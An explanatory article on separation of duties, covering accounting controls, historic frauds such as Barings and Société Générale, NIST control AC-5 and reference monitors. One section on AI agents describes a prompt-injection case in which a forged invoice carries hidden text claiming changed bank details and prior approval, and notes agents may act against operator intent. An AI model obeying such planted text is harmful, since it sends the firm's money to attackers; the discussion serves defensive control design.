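# Separation of duties as a control on automated and AI-driven actions

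## What separation of duties means

Separation of duties is the practice of dividing a sensitive task so that at least two parties must act to complete it. Accountants often call it segregation of duties. The parties can be people, computer programs or, more recently, AI agents. The task can be anything an organization would rather not leave entirely to one party, such as paying a bill or changing the software a bank runs on.

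The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, in *Segregation of Duties* (2025), tells local officials that nobody should be in a position "to commit an irregularity and cover it up". Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe a policy that requires at least k different users to cooperate to complete a task of n steps, where k ≤ n. With two steps and two users, this is the familiar rule that a different person does each step.

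Requiring a minimum number of people isn't quite enough, though. A business also has to decide which steps must go to different people, and that is much of the practical work. Li and colleagues use the example of buying goods, which has four steps: placing the order, matching the invoice to the order, checking the delivered goods against the invoice, and authorizing the payment. Requiring four people may be too strict, so a business might settle for three. But then the person who placed the order could also authorize the payment, which is the combination most worth preventing. So they add a second condition, that different people do those two steps.

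### Four duties and one invoice

Accountants sort the steps of a transaction into four kinds of duty. Authorizing means deciding that the transaction should happen. Custody means holding the asset. Recording means entering the transaction in the books, and reconciling means comparing the books with outside evidence such as a bank statement. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, uses these four categories. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calls for separating a very similar list of duties so that "no one individual controls all key aspects" of a transaction.

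Suppose a firm orders a machine and the supplier sends an invoice for $48,000. A manager checks that the firm ordered the machine and that it arrived, and approves the invoice. The treasurer, who controls the bank account, releases the transfer. Custody here means the power to move the money. A bookkeeper enters the invoice and the payment in the ledger. At the end of the month, a reviewer who does none of those jobs compares the ledger with the bank's statement.

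If one employee did all of this, she could add an invented supplier to the firm's list with her own bank account for payment. She could then approve an invoice for a machine that nobody delivered, release $48,000, record it as equipment, and a few weeks later match the payment on the bank statement to the entry in her ledger. The books would balance, and no colleague would have had a reason to look.

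The Office of the Washington State Auditor discusses each pair of local government jobs that is dangerous to combine. The table applies several of these pairs to the invoice and adds an honest typing error.

| What happens to the $48,000 | Who could do it alone | The division that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| It goes to a supplier that does not exist | Someone who processes payments and can add suppliers | Another person verifies and adds suppliers |
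| It goes to an employee's account in place of the real supplier's | Someone who processes payments and can edit bank details | Another person controls the bank details |
| It buys a machine that an employee takes home | Someone who orders goods and also receives them | Another person records the delivery |
| It leaves the bank without approval | Someone who both authorizes and releases payments | The treasurer releases only what the manager approved |
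| It vanishes and nobody notices | Someone who makes payments and reconciles the bank account | Another person reconciles |
| It becomes $84,000 through a typing error | Someone who enters the figure and pays from her own entry | The treasurer compares the entry with the approved invoice |

Whether the second person catches the typing error depends on what they check. If the bookkeeper types $84,000 and the treasurer pays $84,000, the ledger and the bank statement agree, so the month-end reconciliation won't reveal the mistake. It shows up only when someone compares the amount with the original invoice.

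Approval comes before the money leaves, and reconciliation comes after, when a dishonest employee may already have spent it. GAO calls approval a preventive control and reconciliation a detective control, and tells managers to consider preventive controls first. The firm can pay the invoice without the reviewer, but nobody can hide a bad payment for long without the reviewer's help, which is the second half of Minnesota's test.

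The four duties are also rather broad categories. The Office of the Washington State Auditor divides accounts payable alone into ten functions, and assigns the supplier list to people who do nothing else in the process. Separating duties also protects only the steps that are split between people. If the manager chooses an overpriced supplier in return for a bribe, the order, the delivery and the invoice are all genuine, and every later check passes. Catching this requires involving a second person in choosing the supplier.

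Many organizations don't have enough staff to separate duties. The same office notes that governments with fewer than 20 employees, or even 10, struggle to do so, and it suggests substitutes such as surprise counts or a periodic review by an outside accountant. These substitutes make abuse riskier for an employee, but they don't prevent her from completing a transaction alone.

### Error, dishonesty and takeover

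Separation of duties defends against three different threats, but not equally well. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names all three in its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Authorized users may misuse their powers by accident or on purpose, and outsiders may do so after they have "compromised system accounts". The computer scientist Roger Needham gave a similar list in 1973, "accident, deception, or breach of trust", when he argued for locks that need two keys.

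Dividing the work makes an honest mistake more likely to be caught, but does not guarantee it. The treasurer has to look at the invoice herself, because if she releases whatever figure the bookkeeper typed, her approval adds no second check.

Separation of duties works best against dishonesty. A thief who holds only one of four duties needs an accomplice, and any colleague the thief approaches may refuse or report it.

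The remaining threat is an attacker who takes over an honest party's account or program. An attacker who steals the treasurer's password can release payments but cannot approve them, so they have to take over the manager's account as well. The added difficulty varies a lot. If one system administrator can reset both passwords, an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can perform both duties after a single break-in.

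Separation of duties assumes that the parties do not collude. GAO says that segregation of duties lowers the risk that managers override controls but "cannot absolutely prevent it", because two or more employees may act together. Protection against error assumes that the two parties won't make the same mistake, and protection against takeover assumes that one break-in won't compromise both.

### Least privilege, dual control and checking twice

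Several other safeguards resemble separation of duties and are often used with it. One is least privilege, which means giving each party only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", in NIST's wording. Separation of duties instead limits how large a task one party can be given. If the firm makes one employee responsible for everything to do with invoices, she can have every permission that task needs without violating least privilege, even though the duties aren't separated. The firm could also split the four duties correctly but violate least privilege by letting the treasurer read everyone's medical records.

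Dual control requires two or more people to approve or perform the same action together, as when a check needs two signatures. The term overlaps with separation of duties, and NIST's glossary entry *SoD* treats the two-person rule as one form of it, in which any authorized user can act first and any other authorized user second. A good forged invoice can fool two signers who both look at it, but the employee who records deliveries knows whether the goods arrived. Dual control also needs someone to enforce it. The Office of the Washington State Auditor recommends two signatures on checks where one employee holds conflicting jobs, but warns that some banks don't monitor for the second signature.

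Having the same person repeat a check is weaker than separating duties. A bookkeeper who adds up a column twice will catch some of her mistakes, but the second check won't stop her from committing fraud, and someone who has taken over her account can repeat the check too. Even a second person adds little if the first can proceed without them. For reports on federal grants, the Office of the Washington State Auditor advises having one employee prepare the report and another review and file it (*How to segregate duties to help comply with federal grant rules*, 2026). Having the reviewer file the report matters because the preparer then has no ordinary way to submit it unreviewed.

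### Principals, permissions and control AC-5

A computer system cannot identify people directly, so it uses principals to represent them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial whose vocabulary is still in use, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". A principal is usually a user account. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one kind of object, such as reading supplier records but not changing them. A role is a named bundle of permissions. The firm might create a role called "invoice approver" and another called "payer", assign employees to them, and forbid anyone to hold both. Li and colleagues point out that this ban achieves nothing if a single role contains every permission for the task.

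Principals and parties do not always match one to one. An employee with two accounts is two principals but one party, and software that compares only account names will let her approve her own payment. When five people share a login, they are five parties acting as one principal, and the system cannot identify which of them took an action.

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in the U.S. government's control catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5. An organization must "identify and document" the "duties of individuals requiring separation", which it chooses itself, and "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". NIST revised other controls in a release of August 27, 2025, but did not change AC-5.

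In its discussion of the control, NIST says that the staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. In the example, an employee who could grant herself the right to release $48,000 would then have no control over the log that records the grant. NIST also warns that violations can span systems, a point that Revision 5 added, according to Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*. The manager approves the invoice in the firm's purchasing software and the treasurer releases the money on the bank's website, so if one employee acquires both rights, neither system holds enough information to reveal the conflict.

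### Why AI agents raise the question again

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, software outside the model carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then produces the next step. If the request is to pay a supplier $48,000, only the outside software connects to the bank, using whatever permissions the firm has given it.

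NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as capable of "autonomous decision-making" and of acting "with limited human supervision". In the invoice example, one program can therefore read the supplier's email, judge that the bill is in order, pay it, enter it in the ledger and match it to the bank statement. The program then holds all four duties, as the employee did in the earlier example. A firm that would never give a new bookkeeper so much power may well give it to an agent, because the agent's value lies in doing the whole job.

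All three threats also apply to an AI agent. The agent can misread a figure. It can take actions that its operator did not intend and would have forbidden, which for purposes of control is much like having a dishonest employee. An outsider can also take it over without stealing a password, by planting text in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. For example, a forged invoice might include a line in tiny print saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the manager has already approved the payment. A person would probably find this odd, but the model receives both its operator's instructions and the invoice as text, and it may follow the invoice. The bank then has no reason to stop the payment, because it goes out under the firm's own permissions.

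Official guidance only partly addresses duties performed by software. AC-5 concerns the duties of "individuals", although the discussion beneath it also mentions roles, which a program can hold. The neighbouring control on least privilege, AC-6, explicitly covers "processes acting on behalf of users". In a footnote on AI that executes decisions or actions, GAO asks managers to control the risks in the data and its processing, but does not discuss which duties the AI may combine. NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI in guidance titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). The name follows a September 2026 executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. As of October 20, 2026, the project listed single agents and teams of agents among its proposed subjects, but the outline available for download covered predictive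 AI, which might score a loan application while someone else makes the payment.

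## How merchants, accountants and banks divided a transaction

People divided the steps of a transaction among themselves long before accountants had a name for the practice, though it is hard to say how long before. Most of the early evidence comes from royal stores and treasuries rather than merchants. Lee's *Historical Development of Internal Control from Earliest Times* (1971) covers the period up to the end of the seventeenth century. Willie Hackett and Sybil Mobley collected the findings of several historians in a paper for Stettler's *Auditing Symposium III* (1976) and warned that this history "is still being researched and documented".

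Their oldest case, from Mesopotamia, is also their weakest. From around 3600 BC, by their dating, the scribes who summarized payments had not written the original lists, and there are small ticks and dots beside the figures. The historian Kenneth Most read these marks as signs of checking. That is plausible, but the marks show only that somebody went down the column, not who it was or what they compared the figures with.

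In the Egyptian Pharaoh's treasury, according to Hackett and Mobley, one scribe recorded the grain or silver that arrived at the warehouse, another checked the containers as workers emptied them on the roof, and a third compared the two records. Nothing left the store without an official order. The scribe in charge of the storehouse also recorded what went out. Because he had both custody and recording duties, another scribe or his superior audited him periodically to compensate.

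Ezzamel (2002), in *Accounting and redistribution*, finds a similar double check in the taxes of the Middle Kingdom (2050–1780 BC), where one scribe calculated the tax and another compared it with the harvest lists. Model granaries from tombs of the period show ten staff, including four seated scribes and three laborers who measured the grain. The models don't show exactly how the scribes worked, as Ezzamel notes, so any precise division of duties among them is conjecture. He also describes a later fraud in which senior priests and scribes colluded to take temple revenues for nine years.

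Rome came closest to the modern list of four duties. Hackett and Mobley report that it separated collecting revenue, authorizing spending, holding cash and recording transactions. Magistrates approved a payment only with documents showing that the work was complete or the goods had arrived. But the quaestors, Rome's financial officers, held a combination of duties that is bad by modern standards, because they had custody of the treasury, supervised the scribes who kept its records and also audited the transactions.

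### Double entry and the second reader

Medieval merchants at first recorded each transaction once, in a running list. Around 1300, Italian firms began to enter every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. If a merchant buys cloth for cash, the cloth account goes up and the cash account goes down by the same amount. Total debits should equal total credits, and if they don't, somebody has made a mistake.

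Double entry also makes theft harder to hide. Black (2019) points out in *Accounting and the Auditing Function in Economic History* that a dishonest partner needs two plausible, matching entries instead of one. This gives a reviewer more chances to notice the theft. But the method doesn't require two people. One clerk can write both entries, and the books still balanced when the employee paid $48,000 for a nonexistent machine and recorded it as equipment.

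The method needs a second reader. The Medici bank required its branch managers to draw up a balance sheet every year and send a copy to Florence, where the general manager and his assistant checked it for overdue debts. Even so, the manager of the Venice branch hid a large loss for a while. He had lent money to German merchants, which his partnership agreement forbade, and they ran off with it. Black recounts how he manipulated the books to conceal the loss, at heavy borrowing cost, until the firm found out, dismissed him and sued him. Florence was a separate party, but the balance sheet it checked came from the Venice manager himself.

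### Internal check

By the late nineteenth century many companies had too many transactions for an outside auditor to examine each one. Auditors began to rely on internal check, which meant organizing the office so that one clerk's work tested another's. Dicksee (1909), in the American edition of *Auditing*, an English manual first published in 1892, gives three rules for such a system. Nobody in charge of the cash should also keep a ledger. Each ledger should balance separately, so that an error shows up in a particular book. Where the auditor doesn't check the customer ledgers in detail, the clerks should change places often, which is meant to make it "impossible" for an irregularity to last long "without implicating the whole staff".

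The rule about cash exists to prevent a fraud called lapping. The manual reprints an article by D. J. Tompkins, an officer of a company that insured employers against dishonest staff, who attributed three quarters of embezzlements by treasurers and cashiers to it. Suppose a customer, Brown, pays $500 and the cashier pockets it. Brown's account still shows the debt. When Smith pays $500 the next week, the cashier banks Smith's check but enters the payment as Brown's. Smith's account now shows a debt he has already paid, so the cashier has to cover it with a payment from Jones. The cashier has to keep doing this until he repays the money or somebody catches him.

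A cashier who also has access to the customer ledgers can keep this up for years. If someone else keeps the ledgers and chases late accounts, Smith may well get a letter about a bill he has already paid, and complain. Tompkins also describes how an auditor can test for lapping in the office by comparing the individual checks on the bank deposit slip with the names in that day's cash book. If the cashier is lapping, the individual items will differ even though the totals match.

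Dicksee likewise divides other office work. The receiving department, the buyer and the accounting department must each pass an invoice before anyone enters it. For wages, foremen certify the hours, one clerk does the arithmetic and another checks it, and the cashier makes up the money, which he or his deputy then pays out in front of a factory manager. Dicksee expects this to make fraud "improbable by reason of the number of persons concerned". He also wants every member of staff to take a vacation at least once a year. He gives no reason, but a lapping scheme needs daily attention and may be discovered if someone else does the job for two weeks.

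Robert Montgomery, who edited the American edition, also published his own manual. Its 1912 edition, quoted by Hackett and Mobley, has a definition of internal check that would still work today: no part of the accounts should be "under the absolute and independent control of any one person", and each employee's work should complement another's. These authors saw a practical benefit for the auditor, who could test less where the client's staff were already checking one another. Reducing the testing is sound only if the auditor finds out whether those checks work.

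### From audit practice to law

The auditors of McKesson and Robbins, an American drug company, did not detect its president's fraud. He called himself F. Donald Coster, but he was a swindler named Philip Musica. He ran the crude drug department with the assistant treasurer, George Dietrich, according to Time's *Drug Mystery*. Every year the department reported a profit on its foreign drug stocks, and the accountants Price, Waterhouse certified the inventories. After the fraud came out in December 1938, Time reported that $18 million of the company's assets had never existed and that Coster had taken about $4 million.

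The auditors had compared the prices of the drugs with invoices and trade journals. For the quantities, they accepted certificates signed by at least two company officials. These signatures gave only the appearance of dual control, because Dietrich was Coster's brother under a false name. A second brother worked in shipping and a third ran a sham agency that supposedly sold the drugs, so the treasury, the warehouse and the sales agent were separate parties only on paper.

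The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered hearings that same month and summarized its findings in *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940). It found the auditors' review of internal check at the company's Bridgeport offices unsatisfactory, and thought that many accountants treated such reviews in "entirely too casual a manner". In 1939 the profession had already begun to expect auditors to attend stock counts and to write to customers to confirm their debts, which gave them evidence from outside the client's office. In 1948 it adopted a standard that called for a "proper study and evaluation" of a client's internal control, which the auditor would use to decide how much to test. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, describes a long dispute over the definition that followed. The profession defined internal control broadly in 1949, critics worried that this would make auditors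 liable for more, and in 1958 the profession narrowed the definition.

All of this bound auditors, but the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 put a duty on companies themselves. Hay recounts that investigations beginning with the Watergate special prosecutor had found more than 400 companies with questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, much of it from funds kept off the books. Besides banning bribes to foreign officials, the Act requires companies with publicly traded securities to keep accurate records and maintain a system of internal accounting controls. The system must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization, that they are recorded properly, that nobody has access to assets without authorization, and that someone compares the records with the actual assets at reasonable intervals. These four requirements match authorizing,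 recording, custody and reconciling almost exactly, but the Act doesn't say that different people must do them.

Dividing duties gives little protection when top management is itself dishonest, because a chief executive can tell both the manager and the treasurer what to do. The National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987), usually called the Treadway Commission after its chairman, examined this problem. Five accounting and finance associations paid for it, and it had no power to make rules. It studied misleading financial statements, not ordinary embezzlement by employees. It placed the main responsibility on top management, starting with the chief executive. It also urged companies to have an internal audit function and a vigilant audit committee of the board, which is an attempt to place a separate party above the chief executive.

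The commission's sponsors published a framework for internal control in 1992 and revised it in 2013. It is known as COSO, after the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations. The framework has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Separation of duties comes under control activities. Under the 2013 version, managers should separate incompatible duties and choose alternative controls where that isn't practical. Using COSO is optional, but it became the usual standard for evaluating internal control once the law required one.

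Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the management of a public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and publish the result. An outside auditor must also give an opinion on that control, although smaller public companies are exempt from this requirement. The company must disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could plausibly get into its financial reports. A company can therefore let one person both enter and approve large payments if other controls compensate, but if they don't, it may have to tell its investors.

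### Barings: one man on both sides

Barings was a London merchant bank founded in 1762. Its Singapore subsidiary traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. Nick Leeson ran both the trading there and the back office, where staff record and settle the trades. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the bank's collapse and published its report in July 1995.

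Leeson was betting on Japanese share and bond prices, while his managers in London believed he was making safe profits from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. In July 1992 he opened an account numbered 88888, ostensibly for trading errors, and had the office's software changed so that most reports to London omitted it. He put his losing trades there. He also recorded trades between this account and the bank's legitimate ones at false prices, which made the legitimate accounts look profitable and moved the losses into the hidden account.

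The hidden losses were £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. In January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, Japanese shares fell, and Leeson increased his bets. The losses finally reached about £827 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1.

An independent back office would very probably have exposed account 88888 while the losses were still small. Several people worked in Leeson's back office, but they reported to him, so adding more would not have helped. Barings' internal auditors pointed out in 1994 that Leeson could start a transaction and then have it settled and recorded on his own instructions, and they recommended that he give up several back-office duties. Managers had not made the change when the bank failed.

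Staff in London, as well as Singapore, could have caught him. They sent hundreds of millions of pounds to cover the deposits that the exchange demanded, without matching the requests to particular clients and trades. If they had matched them properly, the money would have been very hard to explain.

### Société Générale: separate staff, one story

At Société Générale, a large French bank, other staff checked and settled Jérôme Kerviel's trades, as separation of duties requires. He knew their work, though, because he had started in the middle office, which monitors and records traders' positions, before he became a trader in 2005.

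Kerviel's desk was supposed to offset nearly every purchase with a similar sale, so that market moves made little difference. He instead made large one-way bets on European share indexes. To hide each bet, he entered an invented trade in the opposite direction, so the bank's systems showed a small net position.

An invented trade has no real counterparty to confirm it. Kerviel therefore picked kinds of trade that didn't need confirming yet, such as those with a start date some way off, then cancelled them before anyone asked and entered new ones. The bank's own inspectors reported in May 2008 that they had counted 947 of these fictitious trades, along with others that disguised his profits.

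By January 18, 2008, Kerviel's positions had reached about €49 billion, more than the bank was worth on the stock market. The bank discovered them that weekend and sold them over three days in a falling market. It lost about €6.4 billion on the January positions. Kerviel also had a hidden gain of about €1.5 billion from 2007, which the bank set against the loss to reach the €4.9 billion it announced.

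Many people noticed something odd. The inspectors found more than 70 alerts over about a year and a half. When controllers asked Kerviel about an odd entry, he gave a technical explanation or occasionally a forged email, and they corrected the entry and moved on. They mostly followed their procedures, but no procedure required them to look into cancelled trades or ask why a desk that was meant to be hedged had such large gross positions.

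The duties were separate and the evidence was available, but the controllers kept asking Kerviel, the man they were checking, for explanations. Managers in Florence had much the same difficulty with their Venice branch. The inspectors suspected that a trading assistant had helped Kerviel, though the courts convicted only him. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's own failings. Kerviel told investigators that he had taken just four days off in 2007, and that this alone should have worried his managers.

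### Does it reduce fraud?

Accountants recommend the rule more confidently than the evidence warrants. The best-known figures come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases, with a median loss of $145,000. Investigators blamed a lack of internal controls in 32 percent of the cases and someone overriding existing controls in another 19 percent.

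These figures can't show how much fraud the rule prevents. The survey includes only organizations that suffered a fraud and found it, and an investigator who has just uncovered a theft will naturally see a missing control. The survey compares victims with and without certain controls, but separation of duties isn't one of them. Median losses were at least 50 percent lower among victims that used surprise audits, though those organizations are also likely to differ from the others in many other ways. The survey has repeatedly found larger losses where several people colluded. This fits the theory that dividing duties forces thieves to find partners, but large schemes may simply need more people.

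Sarbanes-Oxley made a better comparison possible, between companies with known weaknesses and companies without them. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies that reported a material weakness were more likely to have a fraud come to light later. The link came mainly from weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as poor oversight, rather than from faults in particular accounts. A lack of separation of duties in a payments office, for example, would often be the narrower kind of fault. Managers who neglect controls may also be more inclined to cheat, so the weakness may not have caused the fraud.

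Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested outside review in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Randomly chosen villages were told that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the rest faced about a 4 percent chance of an audit. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate what had gone into them. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. It also led to more jobs for relatives of local officials, so some of the corruption seems to have changed form.

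An older claim supports the same conclusion. In the article that Dicksee reprints, Tompkins says that once railroad auditors began to test the unpaid accounts at large freight stations, embezzlements there fell from $10,000 or more to an average of $2,000 or $3,000. He had no comparison group, and as an insurer he stood to benefit from more auditing, but he was also well placed to see the insurance claims.

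These studies support independent checking fairly well. They provide much less evidence about dividing duties in particular, and none of them compared offices randomly assigned to split a job between two employees with offices that were not. The argument for dividing duties rests mostly on reasoning about how it works, and on cases like Barings where its absence did obvious damage.

### When there are not enough people

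The standard objection to separating duties is that small local governments lack the staff. Combining jobs also saves money immediately and with certainty, while the fraud may never happen. Tammy Thomas, a forensic accountant interviewed in the Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases* (2026), acknowledges that budgets push organizations to consolidate roles, but still wants the power to issue funds kept separate. Lapses aren't limited to small organizations. One of her examples is a US State Department employee who could create, approve and sign checks, and embezzled more than $650,000.

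The usual answer is compensating review, such as having the owner read the bank statement each month. This takes a few hours and avoids paying another salary, but it works only if the reviewer sees real records.

Another of Thomas's cases shows how that can go wrong. At a charity that housed adults with disabilities, one employee handled payroll and expense claims and also kept the books. Over ten years she took almost $700,000, including $407,000 in false expense claims. The charity's board could have reviewed her work, but she doctored receipts, gave the board false financial reports and kept its members away from the records. A board in that position needs its bank statements straight from the bank. Dicksee gave auditors the same advice about the pass book, in which a bank recorded a customer's balance. An auditor who had not received the book from the bank should get a certificate of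 the balance or take the book back to the bank himself. Otherwise he risked "never having seen the real pass book at all".

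## Reference monitors and the rule that every access is checked

A firm that keeps its books on a computer may store its approvals, payment orders and ledger as files on one machine. The purchasing software prevents the bookkeeper from approving an invoice, but an approval is only an entry in a file. If she can write a small program that opens the file directly, she can enter the manager's approval herself, and the treasurer's software will then find the approval and release the $48,000. In a paper office she would have had to forge a signature. The firm has divided the duties correctly but gets no protection, because the bookkeeper can bypass the software that enforces the division.

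### The Air Force's malicious user

The US Air Force had the same problem with military secrets. It wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to use one computer at the same time. In 1972 it asked a panel of specialists to plan the research this would take. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), describes how the Air Force managed in the meantime. It used separate computers, ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user for the most secret material on the machine. The panel estimated that these measures cost about $100 million a year, yet two Air Force commands estimated that less than 1 percent of the data in their systems was classified (Anderson, 1972, vol. 2).

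Most defenses at the time aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel worried more about a malicious user, who has a legitimate account and can write programs. Such a user might take over the operating system, the software that runs all other programs and keeps them apart. Anderson liked the term "malicious user" because it avoided arguments about motive. A foreign agent and a disgruntled employee can do the same damage. Embezzlers are in much the same position because their jobs give them access.

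The operating systems of 1972 contained checks, but their designers had expected only accidents, not attacks. Fixing the known flaws helped little. After testers broke into one large system, its manufacturer and a customer spent 10 to 15 person-years making and testing more than 250 changes. Testers then broke in again with less than one person-week of work. The panel estimated that an attack on a typical system cost under $3,000, and that such repairs raised the cost to about $8,000. Those figures are rough guesses from people who were asking for a research budget, though every known team of testers had succeeded in breaking in. Even a failed attack would have proved little, because the next team might be better, so the panel wanted a design that somebody could show to be secure.

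### From request to verdict

The panel based its design on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use anything on the machine. The user or program that makes the attempt is the subject, and the file, device or other program it tries to use is the object. An access matrix records what each subject may do, with a row for every subject, a column for every object, and the allowed operations in each cell. Anderson credits the matrix to a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning, although Lampson's *Protection* (1971) had already described a very similar one.

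For the firm's invoice, the matrix might look like this:

| | Approvals | Payment orders | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | read, write | read | read |
| Treasurer | read | read, write | none |
| Bookkeeper | read | read | read, write |
| Reviewer | read | read | read |

Suppose the bookkeeper runs her program, and it tries to open the approvals file for writing. The request goes to the monitor before it reaches the file. The monitor identifies the subject (a program acting for the bookkeeper), the object (the approvals file) and the operation (write). It looks up the cell where her row meets the file's column, finds only "read", and refuses. If the program had asked to read the file, the monitor would have allowed the request and then checked the next one in the same way.

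This works only if the subject can't lie about who it is. Lampson illustrates this with a system in which programs communicate only by messages. When program 6389 sends another program the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the system puts the sender's number in front, so the other program receives 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender can't change its number. The number isn't a password, so another program that learns it still can't pass itself off as 6389.

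The matrix needs protection too. In Lampson's scheme, the owner of an object can add any permission to that object's column. If the treasurer owns the approvals file, she can grant herself "write" and then approve her own payments, even though the table above gives her only read access. Saltzer and Schroeder take this problem further, using the example of a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get at a file, one has to check whether he can change its permissions, then whether he can change who may change them, and so on. A firm that checks only the matrix's cells for conflicting duties will miss these indirect routes.

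A real matrix has a huge number of cells, most of them empty, so systems store it in pieces. Some attach an access control list to each object, naming the principals allowed to use it. Others give each subject a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets for particular objects. Access control lists make it easy to see who can write to the approvals file, but a firm checking whether its bookkeeper holds two duties that should be separate needs to see everything she can do, which is easier with capabilities.

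### Three requirements, and a system that failed them

Anderson sets three requirements for a working monitor. It must be tamper-proof, programs must never be able to run without it, and it must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

If the monitor isn't tamper-proof, the bookkeeper can simply change "read" to "write" in her row, or alter the code that looks it up.

If a program can run without the reference monitor, the access matrix no longer limits what that program does. Anderson concludes that any program that runs with the checks suspended becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. For example, if the firm's backup program can read and write every file unchecked, whoever controls it can approve invoices, even if the matrix doesn't give them that right.

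The monitor must be small because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. Ordinary use won't reveal a gap, since honest users don't try forbidden operations. In the second volume, Anderson equates "small enough" with being capable of proof.

Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. The hardware had a simple monitor, a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III to read files and print results, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the monitor was not always in use. GCOS III itself didn't qualify as the monitor either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and it wasn't tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open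 to similar criticism.

According to the second volume, the unchecked supervisor was so useful to an attacker because it could reach all of memory and, on most machines, its service routines couldn't identify the program that had called them. A user's program could therefore request an ordinary service, such as copying data, but supply the address of somebody else's data, which only the supervisor was able to reach on the user's behalf. So the panel insisted that the operating system should have only a user's access while it works for that user.

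### What security kernels achieved

The panel proposed gathering the security functions into one small core, the security kernel, and leaving the rest of the operating system outside it. Several groups tried this in the 1970s. At MIT, a project that began in 1974 worked toward an auditable version of Multics, an early time-sharing system. Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer, in *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, found the effects on speed and size encouraging but concluded only that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible".

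Honeywell got further with SCOMP, which in the mid-1980s became the first system to earn A1, the highest rating in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers. The rating required a formal proof about the design, but not about the finished code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of a kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification says. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. It showed that it is possible to build a kernel small enough to verify, as the panel had hoped.

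Using such a kernel for everyday work was harder. The military kernels enforced a single rule, which kept secret information from flowing into less secret files. Some legitimate programs have to break that rule, such as one that declassifies documents by moving text from a secret file to an unclassified one. Designers exempted these programs and called them trusted, but by Anderson's reasoning that made them part of the security mechanism, so they needed the same scrutiny as the kernel. Most computers also continued to run large operating systems. Linux had more than ten million lines of code by the time Klein's team finished its proof. Much of that code was optional, but the rest was still far too much to test completely.

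The panel also left several things outside the concept, including checking who a user is, guarding the building and protecting the communication lines. It assumed that the hardware worked properly, and thought that hardware faults had rarely affected security. That assumption held up fairly well until January 2018, when researchers published the Meltdown attack. Many Intel processors fetched data before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to have it. The processor then refused the access, but the data had already left traces that the program could measure.

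The programmers who write the monitor are also a risk. One of them could plant a trap door, a hidden way to switch off the checks, and Air Force installations accepted manufacturers' updates without question. Anderson had no evidence that anyone had planted one. He proposed that people with full security clearance write the security code under controlled conditions, which means trusting the programmers instead of the users.

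### Complete mediation and safe defaults

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder turned these ideas into general design principles. They called the second of Anderson's requirements complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from a crash as well as to normal operation. The cases outside normal operation are easy to forget, but a technician who restores the firm's files after a crash with a tool that ignores permissions can also add an approval.

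Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the system should refuse an access unless some rule allows it. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired Anderson's panel. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If a firm forgets to give a new treasurer permission to release payments, she will complain the same morning. If it instead keeps a list of people who may not release payments, and forgets to add a clerk who has changed jobs, nobody has a reason to complain and the mistake can last for years.

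### Two keys and two people

The same list includes separation of privilege, the two-key lock that Roger Needham had recommended for computers. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the command. In a computer, the principle applies to any access that requires two conditions to be met.

Separation of duties divides the steps of a task, though writers often treat it as the same rule as separation of privilege. Smith (2012) observes in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that writers sometimes call separation of privilege "segregation of duties" and keep the same definition and examples. Matt Bishop calls the two equivalent in his textbook chapter *Design Principles*.

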